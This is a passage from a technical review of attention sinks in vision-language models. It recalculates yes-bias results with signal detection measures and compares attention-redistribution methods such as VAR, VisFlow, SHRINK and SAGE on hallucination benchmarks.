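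Chan and colleagues don't calculate *d*′, so what follows is a new calculation from their published figures, not a result of theirs. If *A* is the accuracy, *Y* the yes-rate and *p* the share of questions for which "yes" is right, then:

$$H = \frac{A + Y - (1-p)}{2p}, \qquad F = \frac{Y - A + (1-p)}{2(1-p)}$$

On Winoground, *p* is 0.5. The unedited model's accuracy of 0.5338 and yes-rate of 0.9538 therefore give:

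$$H = 0.5338 + 0.9538 - 0.5 = 0.9876, \qquad F = 0.9538 - 0.5338 + 0.5 = 0.9200$$

$$d' = z(0.9876) - z(0.9200) = 2.24 - 1.41 \approx 0.84$$

After redistribution, *H* is 0.8326 and *F* is 0.6750, so *d*′ is 0.96 − 0.45 = 0.51. The edit removed many false alarms but also many hits, and the model's sensitivity fell.

The table gives results for all the benchmarks. The last column shows what accuracy would have been if *d*′ had stayed the same and the threshold had moved enough to produce the new yes-rate. Rates and accuracies are percentages.

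| Benchmark | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | Accuracy after the edit | Accuracy from a threshold shift alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 98.8 → 83.3 | 92.0 → 67.5 | 0.84 → 0.51 | 57.9 | 62.5 |
| NaturalBench | 95.9 → 82.7 | 75.4 → 50.7 | 1.05 → 0.93 | 66.0 | 67.9 |
| SugarCrepe | 99.6 → 98.5 | 84.5 → 73.0 | 1.60 → 1.55 | 62.7 | 62.9 |
| MME | 71.3 → 51.8 | 13.3 → 6.1 | 1.67 → 1.59 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
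| HallusionBench | 92.0 → 65.3 | 88.2 → 55.5 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 53.3 | 52.7 |
| BEAF | 91.7 → 80.8 | 20.4 → 7.7 | 2.21 → 2.30 | 88.4 | 87.6 |
| POPE, all splits | 90.1 → 80.7 | 16.4 → 6.3 | 2.27 → 2.40 | 87.2 | 86.0 |

After the edit, the model was less ready to say "yes" on all seven benchmarks, while its sensitivity fell on four and rose on three. A shift in the threshold for saying "yes", with no change in sensitivity, predicts the new accuracy to within two points on every benchmark except Winoground, where the shift alone would have given higher accuracy than the edit did. The shift also predicts the drop on MME, so explaining that drop doesn't require distinguishing coarse from fine-grained questions.

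Most of the changes in *d*′ are small. If we treat the prompts as independent, the falls on Winoground and NaturalBench are each about twice their standard error, and the rises on BEAF and POPE are between two and three times theirs. The other three changes could easily be due to chance. The SugarCrepe result is particularly fragile because the unedited model said "no" to only four of 910 true captions. With two misses instead of four, its *d*′ would have been 1.83. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that *d*′ can't separate sensitivity from bias when the hit rate stays near its maximum.

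The threshold also explains why the edit raised accuracy in POPE's adversarial split but lowered it in the random split. All three POPE splits ask about the same present objects, and the edit's push towards "no" lowered the hit rate by nine or ten points in each. In the adversarial split, the false-alarm rate fell by 15 points, from 25.7% to 10.4%, which more than offset the lost hits. In the random split, it started at only 9.3%, so it had less room to fall and dropped by just six points, too little to offset them.

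The larger LLaVA model gives the strongest evidence for the threshold reading, because the edit moved its threshold in the opposite direction, towards "yes". On the three benchmarks where its yes-rate rose, *d*′ hardly changed. It went from 0.63 to 0.62 on Winoground, stayed at 1.07 on NaturalBench, and went from 1.64 to 1.66 on MME. The edit therefore moves the threshold towards "yes" or "no" depending on the model.

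### What paired accuracy adds

Winoground's paired accuracy more than doubled after the edit, which looks like a real gain in understanding. It rose because the model gave different answers to the two prompts in a pair more often. The published figures imply 1,600 prompts, or 800 pairs, rather than the 5,664 prompts that Chan and colleagues list. On that basis, the model gave different answers in 64 pairs before the edit and got 59 of them right (92%). After the edit, it gave different answers in 186 pairs and got 156 right (84%).

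The edit therefore revealed many correct distinctions that were hidden when the unedited model answered "yes" to both prompts. A model can have more evidence for the true caption than for the false one and still answer "yes" to both if its threshold is low enough. Raising the threshold can then separate the two captions without giving the model any new information.

*NaturalBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, shows how large this effect can be. It tested LLaVA-1.5-13B with an adjustable threshold. When the model had to give different answers for the two images of each question, the share of questions it got right for both images rose from 38.6% to 86.2%, with no change to the model itself. Guessing under the same constraint would give 50%. This adjustment isn't a cure for the bias, because it relies on knowing that the answers differ, which a model answering a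 single question wouldn't know. But the result shows that the model can often tell the images apart even when it gives the same answer for both.

### How far to trust the calculation

The formulas for *H* and *F* assume that every output is a "yes" or a "no". POPE's splits ask about the same present objects, so if the assumption holds, their hit rates should match. They do, at 90.1% in each split before the edit and 80.6% or 80.7% after it. On LLaVA-NeXT, the assumption almost certainly fails for MME. For that model, the same calculation gives a fall from 0.75 to 0.60 on Winoground and from 0.36 to 0.25 on HallusionBench, where LLaVA-1.5-7B had a small rise.

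The other assumption is that the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for true and false statements, but the spreads can differ. In *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (2026), Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau analysed 11 experiments in which people reported whether they saw a target. The evidence typically varied about 1.4 times as much when the target was there. When the spreads differ this way, *d*′ comes out too low for people who say "yes" readily and too high for those who are reluctant.

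If vision-language models resemble people in this respect, the usual *d*′ makes redistribution look better than it is. Raising the model's threshold for answering "yes" would raise its measured *d*′ even if its real sensitivity stayed the same. The falls on Winoground and NaturalBench would then understate the true loss, and the rises on BEAF and POPE might not be real. A threshold shift alone would reproduce the rates on BEAF and all three POPE splits if the evidence varied 1.2 to 1.4 times as much for true statements as for false ones. But if the evidence varied more for false statements, a threshold shift could also explain the falls. Two points per benchmark aren't enough to determine how much the evidence varies, so the safest conclusion is that *d*′ shows no general improvement.

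### The authors' likely reply

Chan and colleagues could answer that a yes-bias is a badly placed threshold for answering "yes". By their measure, the bias on HallusionBench fell from 48 to 17 points. If attention to system tokens sets the threshold too low, it causes the bias, even if removing that attention doesn't improve the model's perception of images.

This is a good defence of the paper's main practical claim about LLaVA-1.5-7B, that redistributing attention suppresses the yes-bias, but not of the claim that the model says "yes" because it lacks detail from the image and the question. If redistribution reduced the bias by restoring that detail, sensitivity should have risen most on Winoground, NaturalBench and SugarCrepe, where the answers depend on it, but sensitivity fell on all three.

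They could also point to BEAF and POPE, where measured sensitivity did rise. Both test whether a model can tell if an object is present, while Winoground and SugarCrepe test whether it can tell if a whole caption is right. Perhaps extra attention helps the model find objects but not work out how they relate. This hypothesis is narrower than theirs, and their figures can't rule it out.

A direct comparison would be better evidence than *d*′. One could record the unedited model's "yes" and "no" scores for each prompt, then subtract the same constant from every "yes" score until the yes-rate matches the edited model's. If the edited model is still more accurate on the same prompts, the edit did more than shift the threshold. This method doesn't assume normal distributions, and it uses scores the model already computes when it answers.

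Dong and colleagues asked models, in text alone, whether a tool was a wise choice, then reworded the question so that the cautious answer was "yes". In four of 16 models, the apparent caution came mainly from a preference for the word "no". The same could be true of redistribution, and a similar rewording would help test it. When asked whether a picture is free of snowboards, the edited LLaVA should say "yes" more often than before if it has become more careful about objects, and less often if it merely prefers "no".

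## Does moving attention away from sinks reduce hallucination in general?

Methods that take attention away from sinks usually reduce hallucination a little in older models such as LLaVA-1.5. In newer models the gains are smaller, and some disappear. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the sink losing attention, because most of these methods change several things at once.

The usual argument for moving attention away from sinks is that attention weights sum to one, so whatever a sink receives is unavailable to the image. According to this argument, the model then makes too little use of the image and relies on its language prior instead. Shukla and Kira (2026) explain hallucination this way in *SAGE*. The arithmetic is right, but attention that leaves a sink may not go to the image, and extra attention to the image may not give the model any information it lacked.

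### Spending the sinks' attention on the image

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, move attention from sinks to other image tokens with a method called visual attention redistribution (VAR). VAR identifies text and visual sinks by their massive activations. It then selects heads that seem to process the image, which are those that give at least 20% of their attention to image tokens and, in the hallucination tests, at least half of that to image tokens that aren't sinks. In these heads, VAR takes 60% of the attention on every sink and divides it among the non-sink image tokens in proportion to the attention they already had.

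Suppose a head puts 0.50 of its attention on the text sink, 0.05 on visual sinks, 0.25 on the rest of the image and 0.20 on the question. VAR moves 60% of the sink attention (0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33) to the rest of the image, raising its share from 0.25 to 0.58.

The table shows the results on three hallucination tests. CHAIR compares the objects in a caption with those that annotators marked in the photograph. MMHal-Bench asks open-ended questions. All figures are percentages.

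| Model | Captions with an invented object (CHAIR) | POPE accuracy | Hallucinated answers (MMHal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.0 → 43.2 | 84.8 → 85.9 | 51.0 → 45.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.6 → 17.3 | 85.5 → 86.6 | 44.3 → 42.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-HD-13B | 42.9 → 40.6 | 85.0 → 87.9 | 43.7 → 43.1 |
| VILA-13B | 31.0 → 29.7 | 83.6 → 85.4 | 44.7 → 42.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.5 → 30.1 | 87.5 → 88.2 | 44.1 → 43.5 |
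| InternVL2-8B | 32.4 → 31.8 | 87.8 → 88.6 | 43.9 → 42.7 |

Every figure improved, mostly by a small amount. (MMHal-Bench's average score also jumped from about 2.4 to about 4.2 in every model, which is hard to square with such small changes in the hallucination rate.)

On POPE, part of the gain is a shift towards "no", like the one in the previous section. Kang and colleagues report F1 as well as accuracy *A*, and half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes". That is enough to work out the hit rate *H* and the yes-rate *Y*, in a new calculation that treats the three splits as one test:

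$$H = \frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{1-F_1}, \qquad Y = H - A + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the yes-rate falls from 58% to 55%, the hit rate from 93% to 91%, and the false-alarm rate from 23% to 19%. The sensitivity *d*′ barely changes (2.19 to 2.20), so the whole gain comes from a higher threshold for answering "yes".

The results for the other models are less clear. Their yes-rates also fall, and *d*′ rises by 0.1 to 0.3 in four of them, though a push towards "no" alone can raise *d*′. The figures for LLaVA-1.5-HD-13B imply a hit rate slightly above 100%, so *d*′ can't be calculated for that model. Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 answered "yes" to fewer than half of the questions even before VAR, and their accuracy still rose. A push towards "no" alone wouldn't normally raise accuracy in that case, so VAR may have helped these two models tell present objects from absent ones.

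VAR works only when applied to selected heads. When Kang and colleagues applied it to every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest why. In their models with strong visual sinks, the heads that attend most to those sinks, such as heads with 80% of their image attention on them, give the object in the question about a tenth of what it would get if attention were spread evenly over the image. Redistributing the sink attention proportionally in these heads therefore mostly amplifies attention to the wrong parts of the picture. Heads with less than half of their image attention on sinks give the object 10 to 30 times the even share.

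Where the attention goes also matters. When Kang and colleagues moved the sinks' attention only to text, POPE accuracy fell from 84.8% to 70.0%. Chan and colleagues had found that moving attention to the question worked better than moving it to the image, but they edited every head in the last eight layers, while VAR edits image-reading heads in nearly all layers. Whether a given destination helps evidently depends on what the head already does.

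None of these comparisons separates the effect of weakening the sink from the effect of strengthening the image signal. Doing so would require an amplification control like the one in the section on testing.

### More attention to the object, same accuracy

Zhang and colleagues spread the visual sinks' attention over the rest of the image in Qwen3-VL-8B (see the section on testing). This raised attention to the object in the question by up to 2.6 times but did not improve accuracy. In InternVL3.5-8B, attention to the object doubled or tripled, again without improving accuracy. Accuracy stayed flat whether they edited all heads or only those with more than half of their attention on the image, although 3 to 11% of the answers changed.

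This result doesn't refute VAR, because the questions came from V\*, which tests small details rather than invented objects, and the edit didn't change the text sink's attention. But it does show that more attention to the right place need not improve answers, even on questions where the two should be strongly linked.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that the models needed more pixels, since attention can't supply detail that the encoder never received. When a model became uncertain during its reasoning, Zhang and colleagues cropped the most-attended region from the original photograph and inserted it as a second image. Accuracy rose in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.3 points on average over all 40. The three Qwen3-VL models gained significantly on the version of HR-Bench with the largest photographs, where the first pass receives only about a third of the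 pixels, but none gained significantly on V\*, where the pictures already fit in the first pass.

Visual sinks did make it harder to choose the right region to crop. With Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*, the crop missed the object 78% of the time when Zhang and colleagues chose it from the ordinary attention map, and 10% of the time after they removed the sinks from the map. Visual sinks can therefore cause errors in software that uses attention maps, even when they don't harm the model itself.

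### Damping attention to the system prompt

VisFlow acts on the system prompt directly. Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, combine two kinds of edit:

- **Heads.** If a head gives more than 80% of its attention to the system prompt, VisFlow cuts that attention by 60% in LLaVA-1.5 and rescales the weights to sum to one. A system share of 0.85 becomes 0.69, and everything else doubles from 0.15 to 0.31. In the first eight layers, VisFlow also removes attention to text after the image in heads that give such text more than 30%.
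- **Image tokens.** VisFlow looks for image tokens that receive a lot of attention from other image tokens, and on POPE it multiplies the text's attention to them by 20 before rescaling. If these tokens had 5% of a head's attention, they would end up with 51%.

In the AAAI-26 version of the paper, Tang and colleagues report the largest POPE gains of any method in this section. LLaVA-1.5's F1 rose from 81.5 to 89.6 on the random split, from 76.5 to 87.1 on the popular split and from 73.5 to 84.4 on the adversarial split.

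However, the three unedited scores average a suspiciously low 77.2, while Kang and colleagues measured 85.9 for unedited LLaVA-1.5-7B. VisFlow's edited scores average 87.0, about one point above that unedited 85.9. Much of the gain could come from fixing a problem specific to this set-up, such as a strong bias towards answering "yes", but F1 alone isn't enough to tell. When Tang and colleagues ran VAR in the same set-up, F1 rose by only 0.05 to 0.9 points.

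Two other models, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, received only the head edits. Their F1 rose by 3.3 to 6.1 points. In mPLUG-Owl2, though, beam search provided at least 70% of the gain on each split without touching attention at all. (Beam search keeps several candidate answers and picks the most probable.)

The best evidence on the system prompt comes from Tang and colleagues, who left out one part of VisFlow at a time and evaluated LLaVA-1.5's captions. All figures are percentages, and recall is the share of objects in the picture that the caption mentions.

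| Version | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 20.0 | 6.8 | 59.1 |
| Full VisFlow | 15.0 | 3.8 | 63.1 |
| Without damping system-prompt heads | 12.0 | 4.0 | 60.1 |
| Without damping text heads | 18.0 | 6.4 | 61.1 |
| Without the image-token edit | 16.0 | 4.8 | 56.7 |

Fewer captions contained an invented object when VisFlow did not damp the system-prompt heads than when it did. Damping those heads seems to make the model mention more objects, both real and invented. The text heads account for much more of the reduction in hallucination.

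The differences are weak evidence, since the gap between 12% and 15% may be only three captions. Nearly all the caption-level scores in the study are whole-number percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 captions. In a separate test, Tang and colleagues switched off the four heads with the most attention to the system prompt. The share of captions with an invented object stayed at 20.0%, while switching off four image-reading heads raised it to 46.0%. These results don't support the idea that attention to the system prompt causes invented objects in captions.

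### Weakening the sink's direction in every key

SHRINK, the method in *Beyond the Sink Token*, uses the sink-key direction from the earlier section on why sinks form. For each generated token, Zhu and colleagues select the heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image or at least 20% to the question and its answer options. In those heads, they shrink the part of every visible key that lies along the sink's direction *u* by a fraction β. The relative attention of any two tokens *i* and *j* then changes by:

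$$\Delta \log \frac{a_j}{a_i} = -\beta\,\frac{(q \cdot u)\,\big((k_j - k_i)\cdot u\big)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

If the query matches the sink, tokens whose keys lean towards the sink lose attention relative to tokens whose keys lean away from it. Shrinking only the sink's key would not change the ratio of attention between any two other tokens.

The table lists the models by their average accuracy before the edit. Figures are percentages, and changes are in percentage points.

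| Model | POPE before | POPE change | 19 benchmarks before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 61.2 | +1.9 | 52.4 | +3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.9 | +1.0 | 57.5 | +2.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84.3 | −0.1 | 63.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.3 | +0.2 | 72.7 | +0.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 88.2 | −0.6 | 75.2 | −0.4 |

The two positive changes at the top of the POPE column and the loss at the bottom are statistically significant, but LLaVA-OneVision may not have gained by hallucinating less. A score of 61.2% is very low for this test, and Zhu and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it runs too long, repeats itself or never states a clear choice. An edit that helped the model finish its answers properly would raise the score without improving its perception of the image.

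SHRINK also reports that the image and the question together received only 46 to 58% of the attention that left the sink. The rest went to template tokens and to text the model had already generated. The size of the shift didn't predict how much accuracy improved. In Gemma, the sink lost about as much attention as in LLaVA-OneVision, and the image gained more than in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but accuracy improved far less than in either of those models.

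When Zhu and colleagues shrank only the sink's key, LLaVA-OneVision gained 2.4 points on their five main benchmarks, compared with 3.9 for the full SHRINK method. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the gains were 0.6 and 1.5 points. A good part of SHRINK's benefit therefore comes from changing how the other tokens compete. The benefit is much larger for spatial relations than for hallucination. LLaVA-OneVision gained 10.8 points on VSR, which tests statements about where objects are.

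### Sinks in the generated text

Shukla and Kira's SAGE uses a different kind of sink, drawn from a fixed list of punctuation marks and conjunctions such as "and", which earlier research had found to attract attention. Each time the model generates one of these sinks, SAGE collects the nouns and adjectives since the previous one and compares two maps of the image. One shows where the sink attends. The other, made with Grad-CAM, shows which regions most influenced the model's choice of those nouns and adjectives. If the maps overlap well, SAGE sharpens the attention to the image, and if they don't, it spreads the attention more widely.

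Shukla and Kira chose to intervene at punctuation marks because 88.4% of hallucination errors occurred within five tokens of one. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, since if every seventh token were a punctuation mark, 83% of the other tokens would fall within five tokens of one. Their stronger evidence compares SAGE with intervening every ten tokens regardless of punctuation. In LLaVA-1.5, 39.4% of captions contained an invented object with the fixed schedule, compared with 21.3% with SAGE.

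SAGE's headline result is an average improvement of 10.65% in CHAIR scores over the best rival method, across five models. But that average counts three losses to the best rival as improvements, and correcting the signs lowers it to about 7.6%. The main comparison also leaves out the unedited models, so it doesn't show how much hallucination SAGE removes.

SAGE depends heavily on the gradient-based map. Without it, the share of captions with an invented object was 47.4% in LLaVA-1.5 instead of 21.3%, and 38.3% in Qwen2-VL instead of 21.1%. (The version without gradients also used a cruder rule for when to sharpen, so the missing map may not explain the whole difference.)

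The paper behind LVLMs-Saliency, one of SAGE's rivals, points the same way. It finds that attention maps look alike for correct and hallucinated words, while gradient-based maps differ. A common saliency measure multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, which estimates how much the weight matters to the output:

$$I_{ij} = \left|\sum_h a^{h}_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a^{h}_{ij}}\right|$$

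The sum runs over heads, and 𝓛 is the loss. A sink can therefore have a large attention share and a saliency close to zero. If attention looks the same for correct and incorrect words, a lack of attention to the image can't be the usual cause of the errors.

Tang and colleagues computed saliency for LLaVA-1.5 and found that the system prompt was prominent in both the saliency scores and the attention weights. The saliency result shows that the system prompt influences the output, but that influence could be helpful or harmful.

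### Sinks inside the image

Visual sinks need separate treatment because, unlike the text sink, they can contain information about the picture. Some form in the image encoder, where patches can usually all attend to each other, so a patch of plain background can gather information about the whole scene before the decoder receives it. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo and colleagues, October 2025) finds that such tokens carry scene-level content, and *When Sinks Help or Hurt* (April 2026) distinguishes them from sinks that form in the decoder. Moving attention away from a sink formed in the encoder could deprive the model of a useful summary of the scene, while little may be lost if the sink formed in the decoder.

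In LLaVA-1.5, this summary seems dispensable. Kang and colleagues found that blocking attention to visual sinks had little effect on performance, while blocking attention to the same number of random image tokens clearly reduced it. They identified sinks by massive activations in the decoder, so they could have missed sinks from the encoder. But Fan, Tong and colleagues deleted both kinds, and scores didn't fall. The remaining image tokens presumably hold much of the same information.

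The two versions of VisFlow contradict each other, so they don't reliably show whether visual sinks help or hurt. In the June 2025 version, Tang and colleagues set attention to visual sinks to zero on POPE. In the AAAI-26 version, they multiply it by 20 because, they argue, these tokens summarise the scene. Both versions report the same three scores for LLaVA-1.5, to two decimal places. Opposite edits are very unlikely to produce identical scores, so at least one description is probably wrong.

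High attention alone is a poor way to identify a visual sink. Zhang and colleagues examined image tokens that received more than 100 times the attention they would get if it were spread evenly. Only 5% of these tokens lay on the object in the question in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 85% in InternVL3-8B, which has hardly any visual sinks. Suppressing the most-attended image tokens would therefore remove sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B but hide the object in InternVL3-8B.

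### Captions, yes/no questions and newer models

Caption tests don't depend on a model's threshold for answering "yes", but a model can lower its CHAIR score just by mentioning fewer objects. VisFlow's recall rose, so this doesn't explain its average gain, though individual captions can still leave objects out. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, the unedited caption of a bathroom lists a mirror, a towel, a bottle and a cup. The edited caption mentions none of these and says three times that something is "ready for use".

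Caption length also affects CHAIR scores. Unedited LLaVA-1.5 put an invented object in 20% of captions in Tang and colleagues' test, which stopped captions at 64 tokens, and in 45% in Kang and colleagues' test. CHAIR scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the captions have similar lengths.

The two kinds of test also call for different methods. SAGE needs punctuation to act on, and Shukla and Kira say it is less effective for very short answers. Zhu and colleagues tested SHRINK only on questions with fixed options. Of the four methods, only VAR has results for both kinds of test on recent models.

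Those results suggest that the gains shrink as models improve. VAR reduced the share of captions with an invented object by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points in the LLaVA and VILA models, but by only 0.4 points in Qwen2-VL and 0.6 in InternVL2. A shortage of errors to fix can't explain the difference, because about 30% of the newer models' captions still contained an invented object. The gains shrink less on POPE, where VAR removed 7 to 19% of the errors in the four older models and 6 to 7% in the two newer ones.

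SHRINK's average gain also falls steadily from the weakest model to the strongest. Zhu and colleagues also built edits along the sink's direction into two existing methods, GIFT and ACG, and tested them on two early models, LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA. Accuracy on three sets of yes/no questions about hallucination rose by 4.3 to 6.7 points on average, far more than SHRINK's gains on POPE in later models. These gains aren't directly comparable, because GIFT and ACG do other things as well and reach similar accuracy with their original attention edits.

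The effects of model age, size and accuracy are hard to separate in this evidence. SHRINK improved the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL by 2.7 points and the 7-billion-parameter version by 0.4, which suggests that stronger models benefit less. But VAR improved LLaVA-1.5's captions more at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion. There are no published hallucination results for any of the four methods on Qwen3-VL or InternVL3.5, the models in which forcing attention to the image left accuracy unchanged.
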